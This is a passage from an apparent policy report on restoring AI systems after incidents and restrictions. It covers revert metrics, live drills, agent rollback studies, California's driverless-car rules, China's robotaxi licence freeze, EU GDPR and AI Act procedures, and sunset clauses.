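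The share of state restored is the number of items repaired and tested, divided by the number that needed repair. Chen and colleagues would count every affected item engineers have discovered, not only the first one reported. Suppose the utility's engineers find 40 notes, summaries and rules that came from the false reading, and repair and test 36. They would report 90 per cent. If they missed another 20, the true share is 60 per cent.

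The engineers also have to decide what counts as state. When Waghmare and Sufi tested reverts in Git, they counted the contents of files and the markers of a pending merge, but left out Git's internal log of past positions. In a database test, deleting a new table left behind an empty internal table that had not existed before. Whether that counts as a full restoration depends on what the database's users need. The engineers should report separately how much of colleagues' later work survived the revert.

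The rate of failed reverts is the share of attempts that don't return the component to a known good state. Attempts that staff abandon should count as failures, or the rate will look better whenever people give up early.

A repeat restriction is a new restriction for the same cause within a set period after release, such as 30 days. Waymo's second freeway pause came more than three months after its cars returned, so a 30-day measure would have missed it. Requiring the same cause keeps false alarms from counting as repeats. The utility's monitor wrongly fires in 1 per cent of the hours when the agent is sound, so it would cut off a sound agent about seven times in 30 days, and counting those cutoffs would make nearly every release look like a mistake.

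An organisation can also improve one of these figures while making another worse. The utility could avoid repeat restrictions by never releasing the agent, or shorten its time to revert by not repairing the agent's memory.

### Do live drills do more harm than good?

A drill on a live system can cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* describes how Dropbox physically disconnected one of its data centres. In an early trial at another site, the engineers had made a wrong assumption about the building they unplugged. The trial disrupted the service worldwide, and they cut it short.

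Whether drills are worthwhile depends on how often the revert path breaks and how often the organisation needs it. Suppose the utility's path breaks after an average of 12 months, because a key expires or an administrator leaves, and the utility needs to restore an agent four times a year. Without drills, the path then stays broken for an average of three months, until a real revert fails and someone repairs it, so it is broken a fifth of the time. If drills always find the break, the path stays broken for half the interval between drills on average. Suppose also that each failed revert keeps the agent off for two more days, and that each hour off costs $5,000.

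| Drills | Time the path is broken | Failed reverts a year | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.8 | $192,000 |
| Monthly | 4% | 0.17 | $40,000 |
| Weekly | 1% | 0.04 | $9,000 |

Monthly drills save about $152,000 a year, or $12,700 each. Weekly drills save another $31,000 but require 40 more drills, so each extra drill saves less than $800. Half an hour without the agent alone costs $2,500. With these figures, the utility should drill monthly. Weekly runs make more sense for AWS's customers, who already pay for the spare servers and may lose almost nothing during a run.

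The table leaves out the small chance that a drill causes a serious accident. Meta dealt with this risk by first testing regions that were not yet in service and "shadow" regions that copied real ones. Its engineers then cut the power to their newest and smallest working regions, and finally to large ones that ran storage and AI workloads. They decided in advance that some harms were unacceptable, including lost data, permanent damage to buildings and lasting effects outside the region, but they accepted brief errors.

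Staff can also choose when to run a drill and be ready to stop it, which they can't do with a real emergency. Dropbox's engineers could end their failed trial early, whereas Facebook's engineers, in a real emergency, first had to get into their own buildings. But stopping early helps only if the harm can be undone. If one mistake could contaminate the water or destroy a satellite, engineers should use simulation and test the live system only in parts.

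### Reverts of AI agents in production

Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79 per cent of respondents had reversed an AI agent's action and 42 per cent reported losing revenue because of agent failures. The figures don't cover how many of the reversals worked or how long they took. Reversing one action is also much easier than restoring an agent after a long restriction.

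Wu and colleagues also tested recovery directly. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent systems and used each system's own rollback to check the failures they suspected. Recovery failures were common in all five, although the typical failure depended on what the system saved. The failures across all five systems are good evidence that the problem isn't limited to one product. But the researchers chose the tasks and the rollbacks, so the results don't show how often recovery would fail when companies restore their own agents after an incident.

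Standard benchmarks provide little help in checking whether a revert will work. *Always-On Agents* notes that AppWorld and τ-bench, two benchmarks in which agents change the state of simulated services, score whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. A developer can therefore get a top score with an agent that can't be restored.

Some methods have also had only narrow tests. According to *AgentRewind*, one earlier method works step by step in environments that can be replayed, and another handles only web browsing. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) argues that a rollback should be a tested recovery procedure and proposes first trying an agent's changes to itself in a limited deployment. Lonkar has not tested the scheme on a real agent.

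The best production evidence about an AI component may therefore come from Cloudflare's bot classifier. Cloudflare published when the trouble began, what blocked its staff and what it changed afterwards. It believes its new system would catch the same bad update after the update had reached only a small percentage of traffic. But a classifier only scores requests, so Cloudflare could recover by returning to an older configuration. An agent that spent the same two hours sending emails and placing orders would leave much more to repair, and the works discussed here contain no comparable figures from any company for that case.

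## Time limits in law and official orders

An official restriction usually ends only when the authority or the law allows it, so even an operator that practises its reverts every week may have to wait. The wait depends on whether the restriction has a fixed term, a condition for release or no stated end. For one kind of restriction on driverless cars, California drafted a release condition and then replaced it with a fixed term.

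### Avoidance areas

Fire crews may need to keep driverless cars out of the streets near a burning building. AB 1777, a 2024 California law, lets firefighters, police officers and dispatchers send car companies an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies an area by address, intersection or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area, which the state's rules call an avoidance area. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so a car boxed in behind a fire engine may take longer to leave.

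The rule for reopening an area changed more than once. An earlier version of the bill, analysed in California State Assembly's *AB 1777*, required officials to tell the company as soon as practicable that the situation had cleared. The law itself, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires each message to include an initial duration. The California DMV's (2025) first draft of the detailed rules would still have kept cars out until the agency that sent the message authorised travel to resume. The draft also required an initial duration, according to the marked-up text in California DMV's *Express Terms*, so an area could have stayed closed after that time ran out.

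California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text, requires the company to direct its cars away for the duration the official first gives, or longer if the official extends it.

According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department made the change because it agreed with commenters that the draft conflicted with the state's Vehicle Code and went beyond what AB 1777 required. A comment letter on the website of San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, argues more practically that an instruction lapses by itself under the law if no agency extends it, whereas clearing an area takes up the time of dispatchers and first responders.

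The two versions also differ in what happens if an official forgets to act. Suppose officials send 1,000 messages a year. Under the draft, they would have had to clear every area, and forgetting 5 per cent would have left 50 areas closed for no reason. Under the final text, they have to act again only if an emergency outlasts its stated time. If that happens in 10 per cent of cases and they forget 5 per cent of those, five areas reopen too early.

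Five early returns could still do more harm than 50 needless detours, because a car might drive into a street full of firefighters. But people at the scene would see the car and could send another message, which would give the company another two minutes to respond. A forgotten closure would be harder to notice, because it would only make routes slightly longer. The final text is therefore probably better, as long as officials choose generous times, since closing a street for four hours because of a two-hour fire does little harm.

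A company has 30 business days to set up the messages after an official notifies it that they want to use them, so a town that has never given notice can't count on having them during its first big fire. Since July 2026, companies that apply for or renew a driverless testing permit must also certify that staff will answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

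### Imminent hazard

An avoidance area may last a few hours, but the DMV can also restrict a company's permit for months. Under the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, it can reduce the number of cars, limit when, where and on what types of road they drive, or require a test driver in each car. One ground is an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury, a term the rules don't define, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

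The California DMV can act without notice if it finds an "imminent hazard". The department defines this as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood that a severe injury may occur, or get worse, unless it restricts or stops operations before it finishes investigating the risk.

Under this definition, urgency depends partly on how long the investigation takes. Suppose a fault causes a severe injury once every 100 days on average. The chance of at least one injury is about 3 per cent during a three-day investigation but 45 per cent during a 60-day one. The same fault might therefore count as an imminent hazard only because the investigation is slow. The rules don't give a numerical threshold for "substantial likelihood", so the DMV has to judge how high the probability must be.

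For commercial permits, the adopted text from the California DMV treats an ordinary order and an immediate one differently:

| | Ordinary order | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before it takes effect | 30 days | None |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days |
| Deadline for the hearing | Before the order takes effect | 21 days after the request |
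| While the company waits for a decision | The DMV must postpone the order | The order stays in force |

If the DMV is slow to hold a hearing, the cars stay on the road under an ordinary order but not under an immediate one. That is sensible if the DMV reserves immediate orders for real emergencies. But the director, or an officer or employee the director appoints, conducts the hearing, so the department reviews its own judgement.

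The DMV used the imminent-hazard ground on 11 November to bar Waymo from freeways, after Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. If Waymo received the order that day, it had until 16 November to request a hearing on its commercial permit, and any such hearing must take place by 7 December. The order also covers driverless testing. For testing, a company has 60 days to demand a hearing, and the 2026 rules set no deadline for the DMV to hold it. Waymo has said it is working with the DMV to resume freeway driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

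A company can get a restriction lifted without winning a hearing by submitting data on how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to the restriction. The restriction stays in place until the DMV lifts it, which the DMV must do once it is satisfied. The company has good reason to send the data, so the restriction is unlikely to be forgotten. A slow decision is more likely, because the rules set no deadline for the DMV to respond.

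The DMV's duty to lift the restriction covers only the deficiencies that led to it. According to CBS News, the DMV also wants evidence about "other roadway situations". So Waymo could argue that the rules don't allow the department to keep the restriction over situations that had nothing to do with imposing it.

A looser passage in the rules for testing permits keeps a restriction in effect until the company "has described" how it has addressed the deficiencies. The previous rules required the DMV to verify that a suspended company had taken appropriate action. Taken alone, the new wording would let a company end a restriction with a written description of its corrections. The DMV evidently requires more, since it has told Waymo to demonstrate that its corrections are effective.

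Testing permits expire after two years unless the company renews them, but a restriction on a permit has no expiry date.

### China's licence freeze

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis of Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers and disrupting traffic. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that regulators then stopped issuing new licences for highly automated vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Baidu's Wuhan service did not operate while local authorities investigated, but its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running.

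The freeze had no announced end. Regulators asked local governments to conduct a full review and improve their safety monitoring. Permits returned gradually in some cities after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Baidu's cars on the streets since early July, some with safety drivers inside.

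Regulators had also frozen approvals in late 2024, to calm residents who feared for taxi drivers' jobs. Both freezes ended within months, so a restriction with no stated end doesn't always become permanent. The government wanted the industry to grow and companies were waiting for permits, which probably helped end the freezes.

Neither the government nor Baidu has published details of what caused the Wuhan stoppage, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault is fixed or whether the review tested for it. A completed review is weaker evidence of a fix than a test in which the cars keep driving under the conditions that stopped them.

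The freeze also applied to companies whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan, though it left their existing cars on the road. That makes sense if the regulators suspected a weakness common to the whole industry and wanted to limit its spread while they checked. But the reports mention no way for a company such as Pony AI to have the freeze lifted early by showing that its own cars were sound.

### Three months in the European Union

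EU law has two procedures in which authorities act first and settle the matter later. Both use a three-month period, but they have opposite results if nobody acts during that time.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, normally requires national authorities to cooperate on cases that cross borders. Under Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights can skip this step and impose a provisional measure in its own country. The authority must specify how long the measure will last, up to a maximum of three months. If it wants a permanent measure, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, for an urgent decision. The board must adopt that decision within two weeks.

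The time limits on two orders against Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, forced a decision on whether to continue the restrictions, and the outcomes differed. In 2021, Hamburg's data protection authority barred Facebook for three months from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The European Data Protection Board saw no grounds for urgent final measures, and the order lapsed. In 2023, Norway's authority barred Meta for three months from targeting people with advertising based on their online behaviour without their consent. A week before the ban was due to end, the board decided to extend it across the European Economic Area with no end date.

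The three-month limit doesn't cover every urgent order under the GDPR. Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 under a different power, which has no maximum term. It then published a list of conditions, including clearer information for users and an age check, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI made changes and the service returned on 28 April. A clear list of conditions can evidently work as quickly as a short time limit, at least when the company can meet them by changing its website.

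Under Article 79 of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, a national authority that finds that a risky AI system breaks the act's rules must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator has at most 15 working days to do so. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the act prohibits outright.

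If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate restrictive measures as well. If someone objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified, and the country must withdraw it if it was not. Article 79 sets no expiry date for the measure, which is "provisional" in the sense that others can still overturn it.

If nobody acts for three months, an urgent measure under the GDPR expires, while one under the AI Act becomes stronger. The difference is reasonable because an authority has usually done more work before using Article 79 of the AI Act. It has evaluated the system and given the operator time to correct it, whereas an authority using Article 66 of the GDPR acts before the usual consultation. The AI Act's default is riskier if the other countries have no time to study the case, because their failure to object would then be weak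 evidence that the first authority was right.

### Rules for stopping and falling back

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override their output and interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. For the water utility's agent, a safe halt would require more than ending the program, because that could leave a pump running with nothing scheduled to turn it off. Switching to the old timetable would be safer. The article has no rule for how the system should restart.

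In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US standards institute, NIST, asks organisations to have mechanisms to replace, disengage or deactivate AI systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use, and to make sure people know who is responsible for this. It also asks them to plan for recovery and for retiring systems without creating new risks.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about the fallback and includes thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Neither document sets a deadline for restoring the component or deciding to retire it. Both could recommend that each organisation set its own review date whenever it disengages a system, since a general time limit would make little sense for everything from a chatbot to a chemical plant.

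### Body cameras and Grok

California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras is a rare example of a restriction on an AI component that ran for its full legal term. AB 1215, which the state passed in 2019, barred police from using facial recognition or other biometric surveillance with body cameras for three years from 1 January 2020. SB 1038, a 2022 bill to keep the ban in force, failed, so the ban lapsed on 1 January 2023.

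The law's supporters objected mainly to the technology's errors and to the surveillance it allowed. The American Civil Liberties Union had tested Amazon's facial recognition software on photographs of California's 120 state legislators, and the software wrongly matched 26 of them with police mugshots. Better software could remove the objection about errors within a few years. The law's findings also compared the technology to making everyone show photo identification at all times, and more accurate software would, if anything, make this worse. In the release rule, λ was positive for the errors and zero for the surveillance, so a three-year limit suited only the objection about errors.

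The end of the ban didn't depend on evidence, even about the software's errors. Once SB 1038 had failed, the ban would have lapsed whether or not the software still misidentified a fifth of legislators. Police departments could still decide against using facial recognition on officers' cameras, and local rules could still forbid it.

The national blocks on Grok in January 2026 had release conditions instead of end dates. Malaysia's communications regulator required effective safeguards before it would restore access. Malaysia lifted its block after about two weeks and Indonesia after about three, both much shorter than the three-month maximum in the GDPR.

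Indonesia restored access to Grok before it had tested X Corp's fixes. This ends a restriction quickly, but the first evidence of whether the safeguards work then comes from the public's use of the product. The blocks may also be only part of the reason Grok changed, because regulators elsewhere, including Britain's, were pressing the company at the same time.

### The case for and against sunset clauses

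A sunset clause appeals to legislatures mainly because it lets them act early on a new risk without committing themselves for decades. Gersen argues that temporary laws are especially useful for newly recognised risks, because lawmakers can use what they learn during the first term when they write the second. This suits AI, where a law about a particular model or error rate can be out of date within a year. Opponents may also accept a three-year restriction when they would have blocked a permanent one.

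But a sunset clause can also end a restriction that most lawmakers still want. Suppose renewal needs the agreement of two chambers and a governor, and each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the restriction survives only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). If it were permanent instead, and each had a 20 per cent chance of supporting repeal, it would survive 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2³). The difference comes from the default, since the three hold the same views in both cases. In reality their decisions are rarely independent, so the gap is usually smaller.

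A company that dislikes a restriction can wait for it to end. A three-year ban on a product does little to change the plans of a manufacturer that needs three years to develop it. The manufacturer can spend that time preparing for the ban to end and lobbying against its renewal.

The best-known American example had mixed results. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress put an end date on 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. The end dates made Congress debate the powers several times, and lawmakers added some safeguards along the way. But Congress made 14 of the powers permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the two chambers and the president could not agree on terms.

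These were permissions for the government, not restrictions on a technology. The same is true of many of the pandemic powers that the Westminster Foundation for Democracy studied, and the state sunset reviews covered whole agencies. This research is fairly good evidence that renewals become routine when the people who hold a power want to keep it. It is much weaker evidence about restrictions on AI companies, which have money and a strong interest in letting them lapse. In California, the one attempt to renew the body-camera ban before it ended failed, but one case can't show whether such attempts usually fail.
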